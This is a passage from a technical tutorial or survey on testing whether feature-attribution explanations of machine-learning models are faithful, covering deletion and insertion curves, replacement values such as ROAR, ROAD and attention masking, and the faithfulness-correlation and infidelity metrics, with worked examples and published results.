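All of these tests are harder to interpret when features don't act independently. On A's deletion curve, removing feature 3 lowers the score by 2 points, and then removing feature 4 changes nothing because the pair's term is already gone. If feature 4 were removed first, feature 3 would look useless. The soundness procedure has the same problem when it adds features. If we run it on A with the example's score in place of accuracy, adding feature 3 doesn't raise the score until feature 4 is also added. Feature 3 then counts as a false inclusion, and A's soundness is 7/8 even though the model uses every feature that A lists.

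Redundant features cause the opposite problem, as with the loan penalty that either of two bad factors could trigger. Suppose the last term of the model were $2\max(x_3, x_4)$. Removing feature 3 alone would not change the prediction, and the evaluator might conclude that feature 3 did not belong in the explanation.

Consider an explanation that selects features 1, 2 and 3 and omits feature 4:

| | Comprehensiveness (best is 8) | Sufficiency (best is 0) |
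|---|---|---|
| Features 3 and 4 need each other | 8 | 2 |
| Features 3 and 4 can replace each other | 6 | 0 |

If the prediction requires both features, comprehensiveness is perfect and only sufficiency reveals that the explanation omitted one. If either feature is enough on its own, only comprehensiveness reveals the omission. An evaluator who reports only one of these metrics will therefore miss one kind of omission.

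The two metrics can therefore rank explanations differently. In a model with strong interactions constructed by Shanklin and colleagues, the full score is 20. Keeping only features 2 and 3 leaves 7 points and keeping only features 3 and 4 leaves 6, so features 2 and 3 score better on sufficiency. Deleting features 2 and 3 leaves 5 points and deleting features 3 and 4 leaves 1, so features 3 and 4 score better on comprehensiveness.

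DeYoung and colleagues found a similar result with a real model. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, they ranked words by the model's attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each word contributes to the model's internal summary. This ranking scored better than random rankings on comprehensiveness (0.105 versus 0.081) but worse on sufficiency (0.583 versus 0.487, where lower is better). We would expect this pattern if the top-ranked words mattered only in combination with words left out of the selection, but DeYoung and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

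Attribution methods that remove one part at a time have the same problem. Occlusion covers one patch of an image at a time and records the drop in the score. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) reports that, in an insertion test on 2,000 photographs, occlusion scored below a random baseline in three of four comparisons (0.154 against 0.233 in one of them). The drop from covering a patch of a complete image may not reliably predict how much the score changes when that patch is added to an almost empty image.

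### How far to go, and in what steps

The first few removals largely determine the area under the curve, as *Look at the Variance!* notes for both deletion and insertion. A drop in the score at the first removal usually persists and lowers the rest of the curve, while a drop at the last removal affects only the end.

Researchers also stop removing pixels at different points. Most average over all the pixels, but *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) lists studies that stop at 3.6%, 30% or 50%. Gevaert and colleagues mask at most 15%, to limit how far the images differ from the training data. The area under the early part of the curve is probably more trustworthy than the area under the whole curve. It also fits the way people use heatmaps, since few readers care how the low-ranked pixels are ordered.

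But stopping early can hide differences between explanations. If we stop the example after two removals, A and B get the same curve (8, 4, 2) however we break ties, and the only difference between their areas disappears. Redundancy is a more serious concern. If an image contains two dogs and either is enough for the label, the score may not change until both are removed, and with a 15% limit we may stop before then.

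Larger steps save computation but make the comparison less sensitive. If we remove the example's features two at a time, A's area is 3 and the random average is 3.67. The gap between them shrinks from 1.08 to 0.67 because the test no longer checks the order within each pair.

In PGI, the amount of noise corresponds to the step size. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) describes a model that outputs 1 if the first of two features is above zero and ignores the second. An explanation that ranks the second feature as more important is wrong, and its PGI is 0. But if the noise is too small to push the first feature across zero, the correct explanation also gets 0. Choosing a suitable amount of noise would require knowing in advance which explanation to expect.

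Deletion and insertion scores also depend differently on how sharp a heatmap is. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that sharper maps improved its method's deletion score, while coarser, more spread-out maps improved its insertion score. The paper argues that deletion is preferable because it starts from the real image and stays close to it in the early steps, whereas insertion starts from a blank image. That argument is reasonable for the early part of the deletion curve, but not for the end, where deletion has also reached a blank image.

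### Explanations that suit the test

Since the deletion and insertion metrics are formulas, a method can optimize them directly. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) train a network to produce heatmaps that score well on both. Sorting the pixels gives no useful gradient to train on, because a small change in an attribution either leaves the order as it was or makes it jump. They therefore replace the strict order with a smooth approximation in which a pixel can partly belong to the top $k$. Their heatmaps score consistently better than earlier ones. *Explanation-based Training* adds the two metrics to the predictive model's own training, so that the model becomes easier to explain by this standard.

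Optimizing a heatmap for deletion is sensible if deletion measures what we want, but a good deletion score is then weak evidence of faithfulness, because the method would get one whether or not the heatmap is faithful. For instance, it might find scattered pixels whose removal confuses the network even though the network didn't use them to recognize the object. Schinagl and colleagues guard against such pixel-level shortcuts by ranking whole regions during training and varying their size. An evaluator comparing their method with others would still want at least one test that the method wasn't trained on.

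A method can also suit a metric without being trained on it. In OpenXAI's results for a logistic regression on credit records, plain gradients had a PGI of 0.076, SHAP had 0.045 and random attributions had 0.039. SHAP scored close to random because it measures something different from PGI. In a logistic regression, adding noise of a given size to a feature moves the log-odds in proportion to the feature's coefficient, and the gradient ranks features by their coefficients. SHAP also takes into account how far the applicant's value is from a typical one, so an influential feature with a typical value gets a SHAP value near zero, even though adding noise to it changes the prediction a lot.

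### Removing from both ends

An image classifier's score falls when large parts of the picture are missing, whichever parts they are. Li, Du and colleagues, in *M4*, a benchmark from 2023, show how much this can flatter an uninformative heatmap. They removed pixels from 5,000 photographs in order of importance, then did it again with the least important first, and subtracted one average drop from the other. For a standard image network, ResNet-50, the results were:

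| | Average drop, most important first (high) | Average drop, least important first (low) | Gap (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.599 | 0.591 | 0.008 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.628 | 0.204 | 0.424 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.709 | 0.332 | 0.377 |

The middle column follows from the other two. When the most important pixels are removed first, a random heatmap does nearly as well as Grad-CAM. The gap between the two drops separates Grad-CAM from the random heatmap clearly, because subtracting cancels the damage that occurs in any order. The gap also ranks Grad-CAM above Integrated Gradients, because Grad-CAM is better at finding pixels that the network can do without, even though Integrated Gradients is better at finding pixels whose loss hurts the prediction. Reporting both drops along with the gap is useful because the gap alone doesn't show which of these a method does well.

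The gap is the insertion area minus the deletion area. In the four-feature model, it is 2.5 for A, 2 for B and D, 0 for C and −1 for E. Zero therefore marks an explanation with no information, and a negative value marks one that is worse than uninformative. The gap still depends only on the order of the features, and B and D still tie.

In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied the same protocol to Llama 3.1-8B, a fairly small open language model from 2024. They gave it 350 questions about short passages and removed tokens from the input in both orders. Because the output is text rather than a single class, they measured the damage by how much the new answer overlapped with the original and by the model's perplexity, which is high when the model assigns a text low probability. The difference between the two orders is called symmetric relevance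 gain. It should be positive for overlap and negative for perplexity, because removing the important tokens first should reduce overlap more and raise perplexity more.

| | Overlap gap (high) | Perplexity gap (low) | Finding the answer in the passage (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.006 | 0.003 | 0.113 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.082 | −0.039 | 0.147 |
| AtMan | 0.055 | −0.021 | 0.315 |
| AttnLRP | 0.323 | −0.126 | 0.565 |

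The random control scores almost exactly zero on both gaps, as it should. AttnLRP, a version of LRP for language models, does far better than the other two methods, Attention Rollout and AtMan. Attention Rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers, and AtMan weakens the attention to a token and records the effect on the output.

The last column shows how highly each method ranked the words of the correct answer within the passage. Lan and colleagues scored each answer at the best moment during its generation, which raises every method's score somewhat. AtMan was about twice as good at this as Attention Rollout, so its highlighting would look much more sensible to a reader. But it was no better at identifying the tokens that the output depended on, and may have been slightly worse.

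## Choosing what replaces a removed feature

A model usually can't run with a feature missing. An image network needs a value for every pixel, and a credit model needs one for every entry on the application, so removing a feature means putting another value in its place. If the score then falls, the model may have lost information it was using, or the altered input may be out-of-distribution, meaning so unlike the training data that the model no longer handles it properly. The evaluator can learn about the explanation only from a drop caused by lost information.

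The second effect can be very large. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, with the average colour. A ResNet-50 network that classified 76.68% of the intact photographs correctly was right on only 0.5% of the altered ones. New networks trained from scratch on altered photographs classified 63.53% correctly. Most of the information needed to recognize the objects was therefore still there, and the original network failed mainly because it hadn't been trained on pictures like these.

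A change to the four-feature model shows how this can mislead an evaluator. Suppose features 3 and 4 always have the same value in the training data, and the trained model is

$$g(x) = 4x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3x_4 + 10(x_3 - x_4)^2$$

The new term is zero for every realistic input, so $g$ and the original model $f$ agree on all of them. Setting only feature 3 to zero, however, raises the score of $g$ from 8 to 16 and lowers the score of $f$ from 8 to 6. The rise is a real property of $g$, but it has nothing to do with why the score was 8.

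### The replacement can reverse the ranking

Even if the model handles every altered input properly, the result depends on the replacement value. In the original four-feature model, setting feature 1 to 0 lowers the score by 4, the largest drop of any single feature. If we replace it with 0.9 instead, the score is 3.6 + 2 + 2 = 7.6, a drop of only 0.4. Replacing any of the other features with 0 still lowers the score by 2, so feature 1 now ranks last instead of first.

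This would happen if the evaluator used averages, and feature 1 averaged 0.9 across the data while the others averaged 0. Replacing feature 1 with 0 measures what it contributes compared with nothing, and replacing it with 0.9 measures how far this input differs from a typical one. Attribution A, (4, 2, 1, 1), measures the first of these. Its deletion area of 2.5 was the best possible with zeros, but with averages its area is 5.65, which is worse than the 4.85 for an order that removes feature 1 third. An attribution can therefore score poorly just because it was calculated with one baseline and tested with another.

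Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, tested how much the choice of replacement matters for real networks. They scored nine attribution methods and three dummy heatmaps on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using black, white and two kinds of random value as replacements. For pixel flipping, a form of the deletion test, Kendall's tau between the rankings from two replacements was sometimes below 0.2. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. At 0.2, with no ties, the two rankings put 40% of the pairs of methods in opposite orders. Rankings from a similar test that replaces whole patches changed much less, with tau above 0.85. Stassin and colleagues recommend always using several replacements.

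### Zeros, averages, blurs and generated patches

A fixed value such as zero is easy to use, but it rarely means "absent". Black is a colour, and zero is a valid account balance. According to *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), convolutional networks are especially vulnerable because they slide their filters across the whole picture and can't skip a region, so the blacked-out pixels bias the prediction. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives examples in which ResNet-50 assigned masked photographs to plausible but wrong classes. In such cases the mask hides evidence and also acts as evidence for something else.

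A feature's average value is less extreme than zero, but it can be just as unrealistic. The average of many photographs is close to plain grey, and if half of all applicants have no debt and half have a lot, nobody has the average debt. Blurring an image looks more natural because it keeps the colours and rough shapes, but it also keeps some of the information the feature carried.

The evaluator can also draw replacements from real data and average the resulting scores. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two ways of doing this. If $S$ is the set of features that stay and $\bar{S}$ the set that goes, the two average scores are

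$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X'_{\bar{S}})] \qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$$

The marginal version takes the replacements $X'$ from the data without regard to the features that are kept, while the conditional version uses only values that occur together with those of the kept features. The two versions agree for every model only if the features are independent.

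Suppose features 3 and 4 of the original model are both 1 in half of the data and both 0 in the other half. Marginal replacement sets feature 3 to 0 half the time and 1 the other half, so the average score is 7, a drop of 1. But half of the inputs in this average have feature 3 at 0 and feature 4 at 1, which never happens in the data. Conditional replacement avoids such inputs by keeping feature 3 at 1, because feature 4 is still 1. The score stays at 8, so feature 3 appears to contribute nothing. Feature 4 appears to contribute nothing for the same reason, although removing both features lowers the average score to 7.

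For images, a generative model can approximate conditional replacement by filling the gap with something believable. *Inpainting the Gaps* (2024) uses this idea to evaluate explanations for vision transformers, image networks that process a picture as a sequence of patches. The method requires running a second model on every altered image. The larger problem is that good inpainting may restore the evidence that was removed. If the removed region was a dog's face, the generative model will probably paint another one, and the score will stay high even though the classifier relied on the face.

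### Retraining the model on the altered data

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is to make the altered images familiar. Their procedure, called ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

1. Calculate the attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of the pixels in each image, say 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training set.
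4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test set. The lower it is, the better the attribution.

The procedure takes a great deal of computation. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 variants of attribution methods on three datasets, which required 540 altered datasets. They trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs.

Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation are popular methods, but they did no better than a random order or a filter that finds edges in the image without using the network. Without retraining, all three had appeared to work. Only VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared clearly beat the random order. Both calculate attributions for 15 noisy copies of the image, then VarGrad takes their variance and SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares.

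ROAR tests a different model from the one the popular methods explained, so its results alone don't show that those methods are unfaithful. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. That is reasonable, but unchanged accuracy doesn't show that the original network ignored the removed pixels. If two features carry the same information and the original network uses only one, the retrained network can use the other and lose no accuracy when the first is removed. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore describes ROAR as more an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of the dataset.

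An experiment by Hooker and colleagues illustrates the difference. They generated data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label, and all 16 shared a source of noise. They fitted a linear model and removed the 12 uninformative features first, the worst possible order by their standard. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it didn't fall until all 12 were gone, which they count as a success for ROAR.

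But the best linear model for such data gives weight to the 12 features because it can use them to subtract the shared noise from the other four, so removing them damages that model. The test without retraining correctly showed that the original model depended on them, and ROAR correctly showed that a new model could predict the label without them.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) illustrates the problem more clearly with a two-feature example. Each feature is a coin flip, and the label always equals the first one. Suppose the model being explained relies on the second. A faithful attribution ranks the second feature highest, but the new model can still predict every label from the first after the second is removed. ROAR therefore gives the faithful attribution the worst possible score. An attribution that always ranks the first feature highest, whatever the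 model does, gets the best score because removing that feature leaves the new model unable to do better than chance.

### When the gap gives away the class

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the positions of the missing pixels, a problem that *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) pointed out. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution highlights the object, so removing the top pixels leaves a grey hole where the object was. The new network can use the hole's position to answer correctly, so its accuracy stays high and the attribution gets a bad score even though it is correct.

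They analyse this with mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If $C$ is the class, $M$ is the mask (the map of which pixels are gone) and $x'$ is the altered image, then

$$I(x'; C) = I(x'; C \mid M) + I(M; C) - I(M; C \mid x')$$

The left side limits how accurate the new network can be. The first term on the right, which the test should measure, is what the altered image reveals about the class to someone who already knows the mask. The second term is what the mask reveals by itself, and the third is what the mask would add for someone who has already seen the altered image.

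In the left-or-right example, the first term is 0 because the object is gone, and the second is 1 bit. A grey fill leaves the hole visible in the altered image, so the third term is 0 and the total is 1 bit, which is enough for perfect accuracy. If the fill hid the hole completely, the third term would be 1 bit, the total would be 0, and the new network could only guess.

To measure the leak, Rong and colleagues trained a network on masks alone, without any pixel values. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the network reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from one variant of Integrated Gradients, compared with 85% for a network given the full images. A ROAR score on these images could therefore reflect little more than the shapes of the masks.

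Their remedy, ROAD (remove and debias), fills the gaps less conspicuously. It sets each removed pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones all 0.3, the pixel becomes 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, their equations depend on each other, so a solver finds all the values together. ROAD then adds a little random noise to stop a network from recognizing the exact averages.

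The fill made a large difference to how well different versions of the test agreed with each other. The table gives the rank correlations between their rankings of eight attribution methods:

| Rankings compared | Average colour | ROAD's fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
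| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

ROAD skips retraining because retraining hardly changes the ranking once the gaps are well filled. This cuts the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33 and, probably more importantly, means the test uses the original model again. But the fill is still crude, and in the middle of a large gap it can only produce a smooth smear, which is also unlike a natural photograph. The agreement between versions shows that the test is consistent, but not that it measures faithfulness.

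### Smooth heatmaps get better scores

Both ROAR and ROAD favour heatmaps that remove pixels in connected blocks. Song and colleagues demonstrated this on photographs of birds with two kinds of random removal, neither of which contains any information about a model. One removed scattered pixels and the other removed a single rectangle of the same total size. The table shows the accuracy after retraining, where lower counts as better:

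| Share of the image removed | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 0.756 | 0.710 | 0.620 |
| One rectangle | 0.659 | 0.282 | 0.053 |

A network can guess scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but a removed rectangle may cover the whole bird. Methods that produce smooth heatmaps therefore have an advantage unrelated to faithfulness. To measure this effect in real methods, Song and colleagues blurred the heatmaps before scoring them. Blurring a heatmap can't add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. Across the unblurred heatmaps, total variation (a measure of roughness) accounted for 82% to 95% of the variance in ROAR accuracy.

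This casts doubt on ROAR's good results for SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread over the image, so some of the two methods' advantage may come from the shape of their masks. Song and colleagues suggest reporting total variation alongside the scores.

### Training a model to cope with gaps

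The evaluator can also prepare the model for missing features without using any attributions. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs with random parts removed, up to a fixed share $\beta$. Because the masks are random, the copy can't learn to associate their shapes with classes. The same copy can be used to evaluate every attribution method, whereas ROAR needs new networks for each.

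The test then keeps within what the copy has practised. The evaluator selects the $s$ highest-ranked features and removes a random fraction of them, repeating this with different random choices and averaging the change in accuracy. The fraction is

$$\alpha = \min\left(\alpha_0,\ \frac{\beta n}{s}\right)$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the fraction the evaluator would like to remove and $n$ is the number of features. With 1,000 pixels and $\beta = 0.1$, the test never removes more than 100. If the explanation covers 400 pixels and the evaluator wants to remove half of them, the cap reduces this from 200 to 100.

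To check the metric, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to good attributions, so that they knew the correct ranking in advance. The table shows how well three metrics recovered it for a ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. These figures come from removing the most important features, where −1 is perfect and 1 is exactly backwards:

| | SmoothGrad-Squared | Grad-CAM |
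|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | −0.68 | 0.81 |
| ROAR | −0.66 | 0.99 |
| F-Fidelity | −1.00 | −0.60 |

For Grad-CAM, ROAR almost always ranked the noisiest heatmaps best. F-Fidelity's ranking was broadly in the right order but had some mistakes. On a larger image dataset, F-Fidelity ranked the heatmaps perfectly for both attribution methods. For text classifiers, plain removal already gave almost perfect rankings, and Zheng and colleagues recommend it for models that cope well with missing inputs.

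F-Fidelity still tests a fine-tuned copy, which may use different features from the original. This problem disappears if the developer deploys the fine-tuned model itself. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) takes this approach with RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. Fine-tuning it with randomly masked words made masked text a normal input and didn't reduce its performance on any of 16 datasets. This is probably the cleanest solution for a model still in development, but it doesn't help someone who has to evaluate explanations of a finished model.

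A gentler form of removal needs no extra training. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) delete only part of each word's vector, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. A word with an attribution of 0.8 (on a scale from 0 to 1) loses each number with a probability of 0.8, while a word with 0.1 stays mostly intact. The test therefore depends on the attribution values, not only their order. With this change, comprehensiveness scored a real attribution above a random one in 52.9% of comparisons, up from 39.4% but still close to the 50% expected by chance.

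### Leaving the feature out altogether

With transformers, an evaluator can remove a feature without replacing it. Transformers process an input as a sequence of tokens, such as words or image patches, and pass information between them through attention. If the evaluator blocks all attention to a token, the other tokens receive no information from it. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* achieves the same in vision transformers by dropping the tokens for the unwanted patches, while each remaining token still carries its position in the image.

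Lan and colleagues also used attention masking in their test of a language model, because deleting words would have shifted the positions of all later words and might have changed how the text splits into tokens. The evaluator has to block attention to the removed token from the first layer onwards. Otherwise, other tokens can pick up information from it before the block takes effect.

Attention masking takes little compute and doesn't change the model's weights, but it works only for transformers. A network trained on complete pictures may still behave oddly when it sees only a tenth of the patches. The positions of the remaining tokens also reveal the shape of the gap, which would matter if anyone retrained the network. Many researchers don't use attention masking even where they could. For example, *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) evaluates explanations of vision transformers by setting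 their 196 patches to zero one at a time.

### Four replacements on breast scans

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compares attention masking with fixed values on a classifier of breast MRI scans. The dataset has 1,022 scans of single breasts, each labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The paper uses 792 scans for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing, with all of a patient's scans in the same group. In the classifier, a vision transformer processes each slice of a scan, and a second transformer combines the slices into a prediction.

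Two of the seven kinds of heatmap tested, last-layer attention and Attention Rollout, use only the network's attention weights. The other five use gradients and are specific to a class. They are Grad-CAM, its variant HiResCAM, and three methods that combine gradients with attention (Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout and GMAR).

The four replacements were black, white, the lowest intensity in the scan, and attention masking. Black and white were ten standard deviations below and above the mean, outside the range of any test scan. Poolpol and colleagues ran the deletion test in steps of 5%, with the model's confidence as the score (lower is better):

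| | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the heatmaps all score between 0.346 and 0.358, so the test doesn't distinguish them from a random order, which scores 0.355. These values are close to one third, which is what a three-class model would average across the classes if it gave the same output for every scan. Most likely, a few black patches were enough to break the model, wherever they were. With attention masking, the random order scores 0.512 and the two best methods score 0.336, so the gap between random and best grows from 0.009 to 0.176.

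Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement. Their figures support a narrower conclusion. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM take the first two places with every replacement, the differences between them are well within the margin of error, and HiResCAM is always last. The replacement mainly affects how clearly the test separates the methods from chance. (GMAR's position is uncertain, because a second comparison in the paper, also with attention masking, gives it about 0.445.)

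They prefer attention masking, but using the lowest intensity in the scan worked nearly as well, with a gap of 0.153. The black patches therefore probably caused problems more because their value was extreme than because it was fixed. An evaluator who can't mask attention may get most of the benefit by choosing a replacement value that occurs in the data.

The choice of curve also made a small difference. When Poolpol and colleagues counted only the first 30% of removals, Gradient Attention Rollout scored slightly better than Grad-CAM (0.110 against 0.117), while Grad-CAM was slightly ahead on insertion (0.637 against 0.621, where higher is better).

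Their other comparison concerns the two attention heatmaps, which are class-agnostic and therefore at a disadvantage in a test that tracks one class's confidence. To level the field, Poolpol and colleagues made class-agnostic versions of the gradient methods by averaging their heatmaps over the three classes. With attention masking, the deletion scores were:

| | Class-specific | Class-agnostic |
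|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| Last-layer attention | none | 0.407 |
| Attention Rollout | none | 0.413 |

The two leading methods lose their advantage over the attention heatmaps, and Grad-CAM falls well behind them. Poolpol and colleagues suggest that part of the advantage came from information about the class rather than a better way of finding important regions. The averaging may also have harmed Grad-CAM directly, because it replaced signed gradients with absolute ones, and Poolpol and colleagues don't claim that it is the best way to make the comparison. The class-specific scores are the relevant ones for a radiologist who wants to know why the model predicted a malignant lesion.

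The classifier was only moderately accurate, at 57% on the test scans, though it was better at separating malignant cases from the rest. Poolpol and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter much, because an explanation should be faithful to the model whether or not the model is right. That is true of the explanations, but a weak model can still make the test less informative, because if its confidence on the intact scan is low, that confidence has less room to fall. The study used one task, one network and 116 test scans, so the order of the methods may well not carry over to other models, but the failure of the black patches is a reason for caution more generally.

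### Choosing a replacement and checking it

If an explanation makes a comparison, the replacement values should match it. A loan refusal notice implicitly compares the applicant with someone the lender would approve, so the replacement values should be those of an approved applicant, even if zeros are easier to use. If the explanation claims only that the model relied on certain features, the evaluator should choose the replacement that disturbs the model least in other ways.

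For a transformer, that usually means attention masking. For a convolutional network, ROAD's fill is a sensible default because it takes little compute and keeps the original model. For tabular data, the evaluator can draw values from real records that resemble the input in its remaining features, and should replace closely related features together so that the model can't infer a removed feature from one that remains. Fine-tuning with random masks is worth the effort if the developer will deploy the fine-tuned model, or if every simpler replacement breaks the original. ROAR is better suited to identifying which features of a dataset are informative than to judging explanations of a particular model.

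The evaluator can check the choice of replacement before scoring any explanations. Zheng and colleagues suggest removing random features in increasing amounts and recording the model's accuracy. If accuracy collapses once 20% of the features are removed, the deletion curve beyond that point mostly measures the collapse, and the test should stop earlier or use another replacement. Rong and colleagues check the replacement by training a small network to find the replaced pixels. The network found almost all of them when they were filled with the average colour, but made many more mistakes with ROAD's fill.

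The random control should also be as smooth as the explanations. Removing random rectangles does far more damage than removing random pixels, so a smooth heatmap can outperform scattered random removal without containing any information about the model. Blurring a random heatmap to match the explanations' smoothness gives a fairer comparison.

Finally, the evaluator should repeat the test with a second, equally suitable replacement. Black patches at ten standard deviations below the mean don't qualify, so a different result from them is no reason to doubt a result from attention masking. But if two suitable replacements rank the methods differently, and the claim gives no reason to prefer either replacement, the test hasn't established which method is more faithful.

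## Comparing attribution values with measured changes in the output

Deletion tests can't distinguish B, (8, 0, 0, 0), from D, (4, 2, 2, 2), because both put the features in the same order. To test the values themselves, an evaluator can remove several features and compare the measured drop in the score with the predicted drop, which is the sum of those features' attributions.

### Faithfulness correlation

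Bhatt and colleagues check whether the predicted and measured drops rise and fall together. For sets $S$ of $k$ features, with $x^{\setminus S}$ as the input that has baseline values in place of the features in $S$, their faithfulness correlation is

$$\operatorname{corr}_{|S|=k}\left(\sum_{i \in S} a_i,\ f(x) - f(x^{\setminus S})\right)$$

1. Choose the subset size $k$ and the replacement values.
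2. Draw $k$ features at random and add up their attributions.
3. Replace those features and record the drop in the score.
4. Repeat with many random sets, then calculate the Pearson correlation between the sums and the drops.

The four-feature model has only six pairs of features, so we can use them all:

| Pair removed | Actual drop | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
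| 1 and 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 and 4 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 and 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 and 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 and 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Correlation with the actual drop | | 0.95 | 0.89 | undefined | 0.89 | −0.45 |

No attribution can have a higher correlation than A's 0.95 on these pairs, because separate values for features 3 and 4 can't reproduce an effect that the two have only together. C's correlation is undefined because it predicts the same drop of 4 every time.

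B and D are still tied because multiplying all of B's attributions by a positive number and adding the same amount to each gives D. Neither step changes the correlation when every subset has the same size. Over all 15 possible subsets, which vary in size, D scores 0.93 and B scores 0.84. But C now scores 0.78, although it contains no information, because removing more features usually lowers the model's output more, and C's sums grow with the number of features. A fixed size is therefore safer, even though it doesn't distinguish B from D.

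### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, use the squared error instead of the correlation. Their infidelity, for which lower is better, is

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(I^{\top}a - (f(x) - f(x - I))\right)^2\right]$$

The perturbation $I$ is a random list of amounts to subtract from the features. In the example, it has a 1 for each removed feature and a 0 for the others, so $I^{\top}a$ is again the sum of the removed features' attributions. The evaluator draws a perturbation, runs the model on $x - I$, squares the difference between the predicted and measured drops, and averages over many draws. Yeh and colleagues used 1,000 draws per image.

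Because the formula multiplies each attribution by the size of the change, the attributions must be per unit of change. Suppose the model is $f(x) = 3x$ and $x$ goes from 10 to 0. The gradient is 3, and multiplying it by the change of 10 gives the correct drop of 30. Integrated Gradients gives 30 because it already includes that multiplication, so the formula would predict a drop of 300. For methods like this, the evaluator should multiply each attribution by 1 if the feature changed and 0 if it didn't, instead of by the actual change.

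D beats A when the evaluator removes features one at a time, as we saw earlier, and A beats D when the evaluator removes all four. The sizes in between complete the picture:

| Features removed at once | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.5 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| Two | 0.67 | 8 | 2.67 | 0.67 | 24 |
| Three | 0.5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 21 |
| All four | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Infidelity easily separates B from D, but B scores worse than C in the first three rows. With single removals, B scores 7, the same as an attribution of four zeros would. B shows which feature is most important but doubles its contribution, while C doesn't show which features matter but has values of about the right size. Someone who only wants to know which feature matters most is better off with B, but would pick C if they went by infidelity.

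### Every set of perturbations has its own best explanation

Infidelity is the mean squared error of a linear prediction. The attribution with the lowest infidelity is therefore the ordinary least-squares fit of the measured drops to the perturbations:

$$a^* = \left(\mathbb{E}[I I^{\top}]\right)^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}\left[I\,(f(x) - f(x - I))\right]$$

Yeh and colleagues prove this in a slightly different form, in which Integrated Gradients supplies the drop. Both averages depend on how the evaluator draws $I$, so a different distribution generally has a different best explanation. Several familiar methods turn out to be the best for some distribution:

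| Perturbation | Attribution with the lowest infidelity | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one feature with its baseline value | the drop from removing each feature alone | D |
| Change one feature by a tiny amount | the gradient | D |
| Replace all the features at once | any attribution that adds up to the total drop | A, B, C and E |
| Replace random subsets, with Shapley weights | the Shapley values | A |

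The Shapley weights give infinite weight to removing everything, which forces the attributions to add up to the total drop.

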